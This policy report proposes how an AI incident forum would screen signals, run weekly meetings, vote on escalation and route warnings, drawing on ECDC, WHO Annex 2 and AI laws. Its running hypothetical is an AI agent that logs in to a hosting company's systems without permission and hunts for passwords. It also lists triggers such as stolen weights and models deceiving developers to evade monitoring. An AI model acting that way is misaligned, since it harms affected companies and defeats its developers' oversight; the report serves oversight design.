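The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, has held a daily meeting since its early months. ECDC's *Improved detection and monitoring of emerging health threats in Europe* (2005) describes a 10:30 briefing, chaired by an epidemic intelligence officer and open to all staff. Staff presented new events, reviewed every active threat and assigned checks to particular people or units. They also identified threats that might require the emergency plan and decided which threats to stop following. On Fridays, ECDC reviewed the current threats with the European Commission by conference call.

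In a little over three months, ECDC handled 61 threats and had to intervene in nine of them. It made 426 follow-up records, about seven per threat. The number of new threats later ranged from 93 to 251 a year, according to *Health Security and Disease Detection in the European Union* (Ciotti, 2012). Even in the busiest year, ECDC therefore received only about one new threat per working day, which left most of a typical meeting for following up old ones.

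A daily meeting is practical for ECDC because the participants are its own staff. Its epidemic intelligence team had more than ten epidemiologists (Semenza, Lindgren and colleagues, 2016, *Determinants and Drivers of Infectious Disease Threat Events in Europe*). Germany's Robert Koch Institute holds a smaller daily meeting of about six officers and a team leader (*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework for the Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system*).

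ECDC holds its regular meetings with outside organizations less often. In 2025, it began a one-hour call every two weeks with experts from the countries it serves. ECDC's *Pilot* records that those countries wanted enough time to gather information about acute events and did not want to duplicate existing committees. ECDC's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* calls the first evaluation "highly positive", although ECDC was evaluating its own meetings. HAIRS divides its work in a similar way, with specialist staff scanning daily and members meeting monthly.

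Even daily review misses problems that people have reasons not to report. Semenza and colleagues studied outbreaks that ECDC detected between July 2008 and December 2013. Only three of them, with 49 cases in total, involved infections caught in healthcare, yet ECDC estimated from a survey that about 4.1 million patients in the EU catch such infections each year. Many of those infections would never form a notable outbreak, but the researchers also blame the gap on legal and financial disincentives to report.

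### How much time frequent meetings save

If signals arrive evenly and the forum meets every *T* days, a signal that arrives *t* days after the last meeting waits *T* − *t* days for the next one. The average wait is half the interval:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t* = *T*/2

The table adds this wait to the six days the engineer took to notice the connections, and to the 72 days TechRadar reported for Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

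| Meetings | Average wait | Longest wait | Total if noticed after 6 days | Total if noticed after 72 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.5 days | 1 day | 6.5 days | 72.5 days |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 9.5 days | 75.5 days |
| Every two weeks | 7 days | 14 days | 13 days | 79 days |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 21 days | 87 days |

Moving from monthly to weekly meetings would cut the engineer's total delay by more than half, but the false tip's delay by only 13%. Daily meetings would cut the false tip's delay by another 4%. A forum with slow detection should therefore focus on getting members to search their logs before it adds meetings.

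A Dutch committee that meets weekly to assess infectious disease threats provides a rough check on the formula. Its sources include ECDC's daily report. Bijkerk, Monnier and colleagues (2017) found in *ECDC Round Table Report and ProMed-mail most useful international information sources* that when ECDC reported a threat first, the Dutch weekly report included it a median of three days later, close to the 3.5 days the formula predicts. But one threat took 129 days to appear, so a weekly meeting does not guarantee that a signal gets attention within a week.

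The formula covers only the wait for the first discussion. If members ask for one check at the first meeting and another at the second, they can't decide until the third. The average time from report to decision is then 2.5*T*, or 17.5 days with weekly meetings and 75 with monthly ones. ECDC's seven follow-up records per threat suggest that repeated follow-up is common, so this longer delay is a better argument for weekly meetings than the initial wait. It is also a reason to let staff carry out routine checks between meetings.

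### A mixed rhythm

The forum could meet weekly, as Easterly proposes for her council, and still handle some matters between meetings. No AI body uses the timetable below, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Activity | When | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | At all hours | A duty officer in the secretariat |
| Screening | Every working day | The secretariat's analysts |
| Regular meeting | Weekly, for one hour | Core members; sector representatives join every fourth week for a second hour |
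| Emergency call | Within four hours of any member's request | The chair or deputy, an analyst and any members who are available |
| Review of closed signals | Every quarter | Members who did not make the original decisions, with an outside reviewer |

Most of the forum's work would happen in *daily screening*, which requires no meeting. If the engineer filed her report on a Monday afternoon, an analyst could compare it with the hosting company's logins on Tuesday morning and ask both companies to preserve their logs. The analyst could also send other developers a short description to search for, which might help them notice a similar event weeks sooner. The secretariat could close duplicates and obvious mistakes itself, as long as it listed them for members, who could reopen any of them.

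Screening takes time, so the secretariat should check which sources are worth reading. The Dutch coordinators spent an average of 230 minutes a week on ten sources. Bijkerk and colleagues found that two of these sources supplied 95% of the threats in time and took about a third of the effort.

A weekly meeting would probably have enough to discuss. By a TechRadar writer's count, developers disclosed nearly two incidents a week between July and October 2026, and his higher estimate works out to nearly five a week. These are rates of disclosure, not of occurrence, because some of the events happened earlier. A forum that also collected weak signals would receive more, if its members cooperated. If it received fewer than two new signals per meeting in its first six months, it should switch to meeting every two weeks.

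Any member, including a sector representative or a company harmed in an ongoing case, could demand an *emergency call*, and the chair could not refuse, because a hosting company with an intruder in its systems should not have to persuade a group of developers that the problem deserves their attention. The call would deal only with immediate steps, such as cutting off access or warning other possible victims. Members would not be penalized for false alarms, but the quarterly review would check every emergency call to see whether members were using them sensibly.

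The *quarterly review* would cover every closed signal that later produced another report, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose the forum closed 100 signals in a quarter, five of them wrongly, and the reviewers reopened 20 at random. They would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If there were only one mistake, the chance would be 20%. A sample of this size would therefore often reveal a habit of closing signals wrongly, but it would usually miss an isolated error. The sample would also add to the record of warnings that came to nothing, which is needed to answer the hindsight objection.

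### The agenda and the four outcomes

The secretariat would send the agenda two days before the meeting, add members' items the next day and circulate notes by the end of the meeting day. ECDC's pilot used almost the same timetable. The hour-long meeting could run as follows.

| Minutes | Item | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Conflicts and late tasks | Delegates declare interests, and the chair lists overdue work |
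| 5–10 | Reports the secretariat has closed | Members reopen any they want to discuss |
| 10–30 | Up to four new signals | An analyst gives the ordinary explanation and the most dangerous plausible one, and members question both |
| 30–45 | Investigations | Owners report what they have found |
| 45–55 | Watched signals due for review | Members close, renew or investigate each one |
| 55–60 | Decisions | The secretariat reads out each outcome, name and date |

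Every signal would leave the meeting with one of four outcomes. "Noted" would not be among them, because it commits nobody to anything.

| Outcome | What the record must contain | When it would suit the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The reason, and what would reopen the signal | The developer traces the connections to a faulty filter and shows that they were harmless |
| Watch | A review date and the evidence to look for | The cause is unknown, and no other member has a matching record |
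| Investigate | A named person, a question and a deadline | The times match the logins at the hosting company |
| Escalate | The recipient, the known facts and the action requested | The agent still has access to the hosting company's systems |

The owner of an investigation has to be a person, because a task given to "the developer" can sit between two of its teams for weeks. Watching also needs a limit, since it is the easiest choice when members disagree. After two renewals, members would have to close the signal or investigate it. HAIRS decides by consensus, but a consensus rule would let one developer block an awkward investigation. If an AI forum's members could not agree, the chair should choose among the first three outcomes and record the objections. (Escalation needs rules of its own.)

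The agenda has room for only four new signals, and reports sometimes arrive in bursts. Ciotti found that European countries posted an average of 1.92 new alerts a week on their shared warning system in the five years before the 2009 influenza pandemic, and 19.16 a week during it. At that rate, a forum that discussed four a week would add about 15 to its backlog each week. The chair should schedule extra meetings once the backlog exceeds two weeks' work, and the secretariat should put the most urgent signals first.

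A major incident can also take staff away from other work. ECDC monitored significantly fewer events in 2020 because of its work on COVID-19, according to its *Epidemic intelligence*. The secretariat should therefore keep at least one analyst on routine screening during an emergency, when a second problem would be easiest to miss.

### Fatigue, junior delegates and empty agendas

Weekly meetings take a lot of time. If 20 core members each spent an hour preparing and an hour attending, the meetings would take 2,080 hours a year, about as many as one full-time job. A daily half-hour call would take about 2,500 hours even without preparation, and much of it would repeat the previous day's news. The chair can reduce the burden by ending early and excusing delegates from items that don't concern them. The Dutch committee shares the work of preparing, chairing and writing up its meetings among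 four coordinators, who change every week.

Organizations often send more junior people once a meeting becomes routine. This may have happened to a small extent at HAIRS. The HAIRS annual report for 2017 lists two deputy chief veterinary officers for Scotland among its recent former members, while a veterinary adviser represented the Scottish government. But the same adviser was still a member in 2024–25, and someone with seven years' experience of reading the signals may be more useful than a senior official who attends for a year.

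For an AI forum, a delegate's job title matters less than whether they can still share logs and get colleagues to run a check. The secretariat could count how often each delegate had to ask permission before answering a routine request. If the number rose, the chair would call the executive that member had named and ask them to restore the delegate's authority or send someone else. Two in-person meetings a year, the minimum HAIRS expects members to attend, would also help new delegates get to know the people they may need to phone in an emergency.

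When there is nothing to discuss, the chair should cancel the meeting. If the chair filled the hour with presentations instead, busy engineers would learn that they can skip meetings. The secretariat would still send a short note giving the number of reports received and naming the members that had confirmed searching their logs. After two cancellations in a row, the chair would call several members individually to ask whether they had seen nothing or had stopped reporting. Some delegates will admit on the phone that their lawyers have told them to wait before reporting.

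## The rules for deciding what to escalate

Even in a well-run forum, members can disagree for weeks about whether a signal is serious enough to pass on. Escalation rules settle part of that argument in advance. If the rules are too strict, the forum will miss real threats, and if they are too loose, officials will receive so many alarms that they stop reading them. No AI forum has tried such rules in practice, so the best guides are other fields' reporting rules and a paper exercise on past AI incidents.

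### Eight criteria in sequence

Gomez and colleagues designed a set of criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 candidates from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as finance and public health, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in this order:

1. *AI causation.* Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
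2. *Scope.* Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did somebody steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control of it?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges the group as a whole.
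5. *Harm.* What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5) on a five-level scale?
6. *Cross-border spread.* Do countries have to work together to contain the incident?
7. *Irreversibility.* Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each incident has one of three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate. An incident is escalated if it meets the immediate-escalation criterion, or if it causes severe harm and is spreading across borders. *Alert* means countries should share information or offer help, for example after a revealing near miss. *Discard* means only that the incident needs no international response, so a discarded incident may still be serious.

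The criteria exclude intent because assessors can rarely establish it early. Countries likewise must report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. A forum should follow this rule rather than adopt the federal definition of a control incident, which depends on whether anyone instructed the agent.

### The test on ten incidents

For each of ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues asked whether their criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

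| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users made non-consensual sexual images with Grok | Escalate | Severity of the group as a whole |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the group as a whole |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
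| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Moltbook left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
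| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a dangerous user | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, and were less reliable for harm that builds up gradually. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories of harm, but the scale has no way to combine those scores.

A forum might want to treat some of the discarded cases differently. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. Discarding the case is reasonable when deciding whether to involve other governments, but a forum that applied this filter strictly would reject most weak signals. A forum could instead ask developers to search their logs for related conversations, and close the case only if the developers found nothing.

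In the case of the dangerous user, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations before the user carried out a school shooting. A warning like that should go to the police rather than an AI forum, but the forum could still ask whether other developers have the same gap in their procedures.

Gomez and colleagues list the coding agent incident under loss of control. Loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, yet this incident received only an alert. That decision may well be right, but two assessors could easily read "loss of control" differently, so an automatic trigger needs more precise wording.

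The test used only ten incidents and relied on the assessors' own judgment. Most of the incidents were already known to be serious, so the test also provides almost no evidence about how many harmless events the criteria would escalate. Gomez and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises with several kinds of participants as a further check. Those exercises should include many ordinary bugs.

### Four faults in existing rules

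Gomez and colleagues also used the incidents to examine the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's AI safety law. They found four faults that would cause authorities to miss incidents:

- *Waiting for harm.* Developers mostly don't have to report until someone has suffered harm, even when they can see the danger earlier.
- *Judging each event alone.* Neither law requires anyone to assess related events together.
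- *Using thresholds that nobody can test.* A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a fundamental right.
- *Looking only for separate events.* This leaves out standing conditions, such as the psychological harm in the test.

For a forum that collects early warnings, waiting for harm before escalating is the most important fault. Gomez and colleagues argue that escalation before harm is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer may detect the theft of its model weights, but it will not see what the thief does with the model and cannot get the copy back.

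In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable substitutes for hard-to-test thresholds before an incident happens. For instance, a forum could replace "serious intrusion" with "the agent logged in to an account it had no permission to use".

### Triggers already written into law

#### California and the European Union

The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

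- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The deception category is the only one of the four that does not require harm, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Gomez and colleagues write that theft of model weights also counts if it causes property damage, but they cite the law's whistleblower chapter. The definition that governs developers' reports mentions only death and bodily injury.

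This wording probably explains why the Hugging Face break-in, which GovAI used to illustrate gaps in reporting rules, fell below the state's threshold, since nobody is known to have died or been injured. A thief could also copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

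The EU's rules cover a different set of systems. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or ten if someone has died, according to the European Commission's online copy, *Article 73*. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Providers may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, which is a sensible rule for a forum too.

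Article 73 would not cover the hypothetical agent, which runs on an unreleased general-purpose model. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left that duty out of its draft guidance on serious incidents.

Even for high-risk systems, officials have found the threshold hard to explain. The AI Act required guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission did not publish its draft until September 26 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

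#### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for computer failures at banks and other financial firms. As Gomez and colleagues summarize them, its thresholds include:

- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

A bank can check these numbers during an incident, and the financial threshold is roughly one ten-thousandth of California's. But the numbers measure disruption that has already happened. The hypothetical agent would score zero on all of them while it explored the hosting company's systems. A forum could use similar figures to decide how urgent a visible incident is, but it needs other criteria for early warnings.

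#### Public health

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, come closest to what a forum needs. Countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that *may* constitute an international emergency, without waiting for one to develop. Annex 2 sorts these events in two ways.

Four diseases are on an always-notify list: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A single case is enough. For other events, officials answer four questions:

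1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if its officials answer "yes" to two of the questions. Officials must always work through the questions for some diseases, such as cholera and Ebola. Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 also direct them to do so for events of unknown cause, particularly clusters of severe respiratory disease. A short automatic list combined with a few broad questions would suit AI well, because nobody can list every dangerous behaviour in advance.

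### How consistently officials apply Annex 2

People can disagree about how to answer broad questions. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues measured the extent of this disagreement in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* From November 2009 to January 2010, they asked the national offices responsible for contacting WHO to assess ten invented events, and 142 countries replied. Seven experts judged the same events separately.

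The median level of agreement among countries was 78%. For six events, between 76% and 91% of the countries agreed that they should notify WHO. On the other four, the majority was only 54% to 60%. Officials agreed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, but they disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue fever, partly because nobody had defined how large a rise would count.

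The typical country identified four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable. It also wanted to notify WHO about two of the four events that the experts considered not notifiable. The numbers are small, but a larger study also found a tendency to over-report.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) applied Annex 2 to 175 past events, using only information available at the time. A panel of three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. Annex 2 flagged 44 of the 46 events the panel judged to be of concern, but also 80 of the other 129.

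Edelstein and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade while countries report few events, because missing a dangerous outbreak could be disastrous. An AI forum would have a harder time, because perhaps 1% of its signals would be real concerns, compared with about a quarter of the events in their sample. With the same error rates, a forum that received 200 signals, two of them real threats, would escalate about 123 harmless ones. Clearer questions would help. In the study, predictions about seriousness matched the later verdict only 50% of the time, compared with 81% for predictions about international spread.

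In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, officials in 64% of countries departed from the two-question rule at least once, usually by deciding not to notify. Following the rule strictly would have produced significantly more false alarms without catching significantly more of the notifiable events. This suggests that a forum should let experienced assessors depart from a score, as long as they explain why.

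But good criteria can't make people report. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found these national offices were not yet a major source of early information about events. The need for internal approval may be one reason. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 of the offices. Most thought the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO was reasonable, but 40% first needed clearance from two or three people or offices, which caused delays.

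### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A forum can't decide how many false alarms to tolerate without comparing their cost with the cost of missing a threat. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *L* the loss that escalation would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. If the forum does nothing, it expects to lose *pL*. If it escalates, it expects to waste (1 − *p*)*C*. It should therefore escalate when

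*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Most signals have a small *p*, so 1 − *p* is close to 1. The rule then simplifies to escalating when the probability times the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of a false alarm, or *pL* > *C*.

Suppose a false alarm costs $100,000 in officials' time, interrupted work and lost credibility, while a prompt warning about a real threat would prevent $10 million in damage. The forum should then escalate any signal with more than about a 1% chance of being real, so members who wait until they believe the threat is real will escalate far too late.

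The calculation uses only the loss that escalation can prevent. If the recipient could prevent only a tenth of the damage, *L* would fall to $1 million and the threshold would rise to about 9%. A frightening event may not be worth escalating if nobody can do anything about it. A stolen password is less dramatic but may be urgent, because somebody can still revoke it.

Sometimes the forum should check a signal before escalating it. If the signal has a 2% chance of being real, escalating immediately is worth 0.02 × $10 million − 0.98 × $100,000, or $102,000. Suppose an analyst can find out in an hour whether the signal is real, and the delay makes 1% of the loss unavoidable. Ignoring the small cost of the check, the expected benefit rises to 0.02 × $9.9 million, or $198,000, because the forum avoids false alarms. But if the check takes two days and the delay makes half the loss unavoidable,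 the expected benefit is only $100,000, and the forum should escalate immediately.

These figures are invented, and nobody will know *p* precisely. The rule is still useful because members often only need to judge whether the probability is above or below a rough threshold.

It can also go badly wrong, because anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify escalating almost anything, however unlikely. The forum should count a loss only if it follows from a plausible explanation of the evidence and the recipient could take a specific step to prevent it. The forum should also account for *C* growing as alarms accumulate, since an official who reads the third false alarm of the year carefully may ignore the thirtieth.

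### How many votes to require

The members will disagree about *p*, so the forum needs a way to combine their judgments. Suppose seven assessors each vote on whether to escalate a signal. Each has a 60% chance of recognizing a real threat and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless signal, and their errors are independent. If escalation takes at least two votes, the forum will catch a real threat unless no assessor or only one votes for it:

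1 − 0.4⁷ − 7(0.6)(0.4⁶) = 0.98

The table gives the results for different rules. The two columns on alarms assume 200 signals, about as many as a forum would consider in a year at four new signals a week. They also assume that two of the 200 are real threats.

| Votes needed | Real threats caught | Harmless signals escalated | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 99.8% | 52% | 2.0 | 103 |
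| 2 of 7 | 98% | 15% | 2.0 | 30 |
| 3 of 7 | 90% | 2.6% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A simple majority, the obvious choice for a committee, would miss 29% of real threats here. The two-vote rule misses very few, but it raises about 30 false alarms for every two true ones, or roughly one false alarm every 12 days.

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to raise a false alarm. With these figures, requiring four votes gives the lowest expected harm if a missed threat is up to about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Three votes are best between 12 and about 160 times, and two between 160 and about 2,100. Beyond that, a single vote should be enough. In the earlier example the ratio was 100, so the forum should require three votes. It should require fewer when many lives are at risk.

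#### When assessors make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the assessors err independently, but they will all read the same summary from the secretariat and may share the same training. Suppose that for half the signals, all seven adopt one common judgment with the same error rates as a single assessor's, and for the other half they judge independently.

The two-vote rule would then catch 79% of real threats instead of 98%, so it would miss about 11 times as many. The four-vote rule would wrongly escalate 5% of harmless signals instead of 0.3%. Extra votes add little under any rule when people are repeating one another.

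The forum can reduce this problem by having assessors vote before they discuss a case, and by choosing assessors who know different things. Edelstein and colleagues similarly kept their experts from discussing the events or seeing one another's opinions. Assessors should also be able to read the original records, because a summary that omits a crucial detail will mislead all seven.

#### When assessors are less accurate or have an interest

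Assessors' error rates matter just as much. The officials whom Haustein and colleagues surveyed typically caught 80% of notifiable events and wrongly flagged half of the others. If seven independent assessors had the same error rates, a rule requiring at least two votes would escalate 94% of harmless signals. A forum should therefore test its assessors on invented cases before choosing its voting rule. Practice may reduce these errors, since officials who used Annex 2 more often tended to agree more with the experts.

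A loose rule also makes it easier for a competitor to force escalations. If one of the seven assessors always voted to escalate cases about a rival's models, the two-vote rule would require only one more vote and would wrongly escalate 47% of harmless signals about those models instead of 15%. An assessor who always voted against escalation to protect a company would do more damage under a strict rule. With one such assessor, a four-vote rule would catch 54% of real threats instead of 71%.

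### A sample set of rules

The following rules combine automatic triggers with scored ones, as Annex 2 does. They are an illustration, and no AI body uses them.

#### Automatic triggers

The forum would escalate if it had credible evidence that any of these had happened:

- An agent has entered an outside party's systems without permission and may still have access.
- Somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights, or an agent has copied them to an outside system.
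- A model has given someone outside a test substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A developer cannot locate or stop a running copy of its model.
- A model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

None of these triggers requires harm or proof of the event's cause. A claim would count as "credible" if it were supported by at least one record the agent could not have altered or one first-hand account from a named person. The chair could add a note expressing doubt but could not withhold the warning.

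#### Scored triggers

Seven assessors would consider other signals that might need escalation. Two would come from developers, two from cloud and hosting companies, two from outside evaluators and one from the government's technical staff. Each would answer four questions adapted from Annex 2.

| Question | When to answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Could the harm be serious? | A plausible explanation involves death or injury, the loss of an essential service, or harm to more than 100,000 people |
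| Is the behaviour unexpected? | Tests of similar models have not shown it, or the developer cannot explain it |
| Could it spread? | Other organizations use the same model, testing tool or contractor |
| Is time running out? | Waiting a week would let the damage grow or the evidence expire |

An assessor who answered "yes" twice would normally vote to escalate, but could depart from the score and explain why. Three votes would be enough to escalate. If a signal got fewer, the forum could still alert its members and the sector ISACs, much like the middle outcome in Gomez and colleagues' criteria, and keep investigating.

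#### The minority right

Two assessors could escalate a signal by themselves if a plausible explanation for it involved many deaths or irreversible damage. They would have to come from different organizations, at least one of which did not compete with the affected developer. This would make it harder for rivals to use the rule against each other, while still letting two honest assessors act when the rest of the panel was complacent.

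Assessors who fear blame may overuse the minority right. The quarterly review would therefore count the escalations made under it and record what each one led to. If nearly all of them came to nothing, the forum should tighten the definition of irreversible damage before it considered abolishing the right.

#### Recusal

Assessors with a conflict of interest, including the affected developer's delegate, would leave before the vote, and a reserve assessor from the same group would take each empty seat. If one seat stayed empty, leaving six independent assessors instead of seven, the three-vote rule would catch 82% of real threats rather than 90%. A company harmed by the agent would give evidence but not vote, because it also has an interest in the result.

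#### Deadlines

The secretariat would send an automatic escalation within four hours of receiving credible evidence, at any time of day. For scored signals, the assessors would have 24 hours to vote, and the secretariat would then have four hours to send the warning. If fewer than five voted in time, the chair would decide the same day. Assessors could wait for a quick check only if its result would arrive before the deadline.

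To avoid the delays that Anema and colleagues found, assessors would have standing authority to vote without asking their employers. The secretariat could send an incomplete warning and add to it later.

#### Written reasons

Each assessor would record the four answers and a sentence of explanation before seeing anyone else's. If the forum decided not to escalate, the chair would write down why and what new evidence would change the decision. A dissenting assessor could add a note, which would stay in the file.

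These records would let the forum measure each assessor's accuracy, but only slowly, because real threats would be rare. If two occurred each year, collecting 20 would take a decade. The secretariat could instead send each assessor 20 invented threats a year, mixed with invented harmless cases. An assessor who catches 60% of threats should recognize about 12 of the 20, and one who catches 90% about 18.

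The hypothetical agent's 14 connections would meet none of the automatic triggers, because they do not show that the agent entered anyone's systems. An assessor might answer "yes" to the questions about spread and time, since other developers use the same outside testing firm and the hosting company will eventually delete its logs. Those answers would make one vote, and the other six assessors might reasonably blame a faulty filter. Once the secretariat found that the agent's connections matched the hosting company's login records, the trigger for unauthorized access would apply. The secretariat would then have four hours to send the warning, even if all seven assessors still suspected a bug.

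## Who receives an escalation and what must follow

Once the agent's connections match the hosting company's login records, the secretariat has four hours to send a warning. If it emails CISA, the NSA and NIST's CAISI together and copies in the developer, each agency can reasonably assume that another is handling it, and the developer may wait for the government to ask a question. The agent could then still have the password on Friday, even though all four organizations received the warning.

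The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. It records the views, neither of them a consensus, that unclear authority wastes critical time in a crisis and that reporting rules without enforcement document incidents faster but don't prevent them. The forum should therefore address each escalation to one named person, with a named deputy, and ask for something that person can do. Everyone else gets a copy for information. If the recipient does not acknowledge the warning within an hour, the secretariat calls the deputy.

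### What each recipient can order

| Recipient | Can order | Can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's leadership | Its own staff to stop an agent, cancel its passwords or delay a release | Checks by other companies |
| Sector regulator | A firm it supervises, such as a bank, to stop using an unsafe system | In most cases, changes to the model itself |
| Technical institute, such as CAISSI | Its own staff to run tests | Access to a model or its logs |
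| National security official | Action by agencies under their authority | In most cases, a pause by a private company |
| Foreign government | Action by companies and networks on its territory | Action by a developer abroad |

The developer's leadership can usually act fastest, because its staff can stop a running agent within minutes. Clayton has also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks someone, MeriTalk reported. But executives may hesitate to interrupt valuable work or admit a fault. The Future Society recommends "circuit breakers", which halt a system automatically when it meets conditions agreed in advance, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. It also wants staff to have a protected way to raise concerns outside their normal management chain.

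Technical institutes see models early because developers trust them, and The Future Society points out that enforcement powers would undermine that access. Regulators have those powers but often lack the expertise to use them, and few formal arrangements connect regulators with institutes. The European Union has gone furthest in combining the two roles. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, ask developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers. But the AI Act was written mainly for models on the market, so it is less clear whether these powers cover an unreleased model that is still being tested.

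A senior security official, like the accountable White House official in Easterly's proposal, can bring agencies together and reach a chief executive quickly. If the company refused to cooperate, the official would still have to rely on persuasion or another agency's legal powers. The Super Intelligence Force could fill this role for now, but it may not outlast its 120-day assignment.

The best arrangement is for the forum to send the warning to two people at the same time. It would ask the developer's named executive to contain the agent, and ask one accountable government official to make sure that this happened and deal with anything the developer could not fix. If the forum told the developer first and waited for an answer, the developer could delay the warning to the official by not replying. A sector regulator would also receive the warning when a firm it supervises was affected.

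### A ladder of responses

The steps below run from the least intrusive response to the most. They are an illustration, and no AI body uses them.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Duty analyst | Answer within 24 hours | Ask the developer whether the agent could reach the internet |
| Request for evidence | Chair | Preserve at once, deliver within 48 hours | Ask both companies for their login and network records |
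| Warning to members | Head of the secretariat | Within 4 hours of a match | Describe the behaviour and how to search for it |
| Targeted testing | CAISSI or an outside evaluator | First results within 5 days | See whether the model looks for passwords again in a sealed test |
| Request to restrict a system | Accountable official | Company acts or explains within 12 hours | Ask the developer to cut the model's internet access |
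| Emergency coordination | Accountable official | First call within 2 hours, then daily | Bring together both companies and CISA |
| Public warning | Accountable official | Decision within 24 hours, weekly review | Tell the hosting company's customers to change their passwords |

A case that used all the time allowed at every step would take almost ten days to produce a public warning. The forum must therefore be able to skip steps. A case involving an agent that still has access to someone's systems would go straight to emergency coordination, and staff would ask for evidence during the call. If a company missed a deadline, its case would move up a step, so the company would gain nothing by staying silent.

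The request to restrict a system has to come from the official and go to one company. If members agreed among themselves to restrict their models, that could create the same antitrust problems as a joint delay.

#### Lowering an alert

Every alert would have a review date, on which its owner had to renew or lower it in writing. It would not lapse automatically, because an alert about an active intruder could then end just because its owner was busy that week. In the hypothetical case, the official could lower the alert once the developer had stopped the agent and cancelled the password, and the hosting company's own records had shown no further access for seven days. The developer's word alone would not be enough, because the developer has the strongest interest in ending the alert early.

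The secretariat would send the notice to everyone who received the original warning and tell them which precautions they could drop. If the warning was false, the secretariat should say so in the notice and give the real cause, because members who learn this from a news report will trust the next warning less.

#### Telling the reporter

The engineer who recorded the 14 connections should get a receipt and a case number the same day, the first decision within a week, and a closing note. The note would cover what the forum concluded, whether anyone acted, and whether she needed to do anything else. If the evidence was classified, the official would write her a sentence without classified details, such as "Your report matched another, and the developer has closed the route."

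The note should reach the engineer as well as her company's lawyers. A member of the public could look up the outcome with the case number. Each quarter, the secretariat would publish the share of people filing reports who heard back on time.

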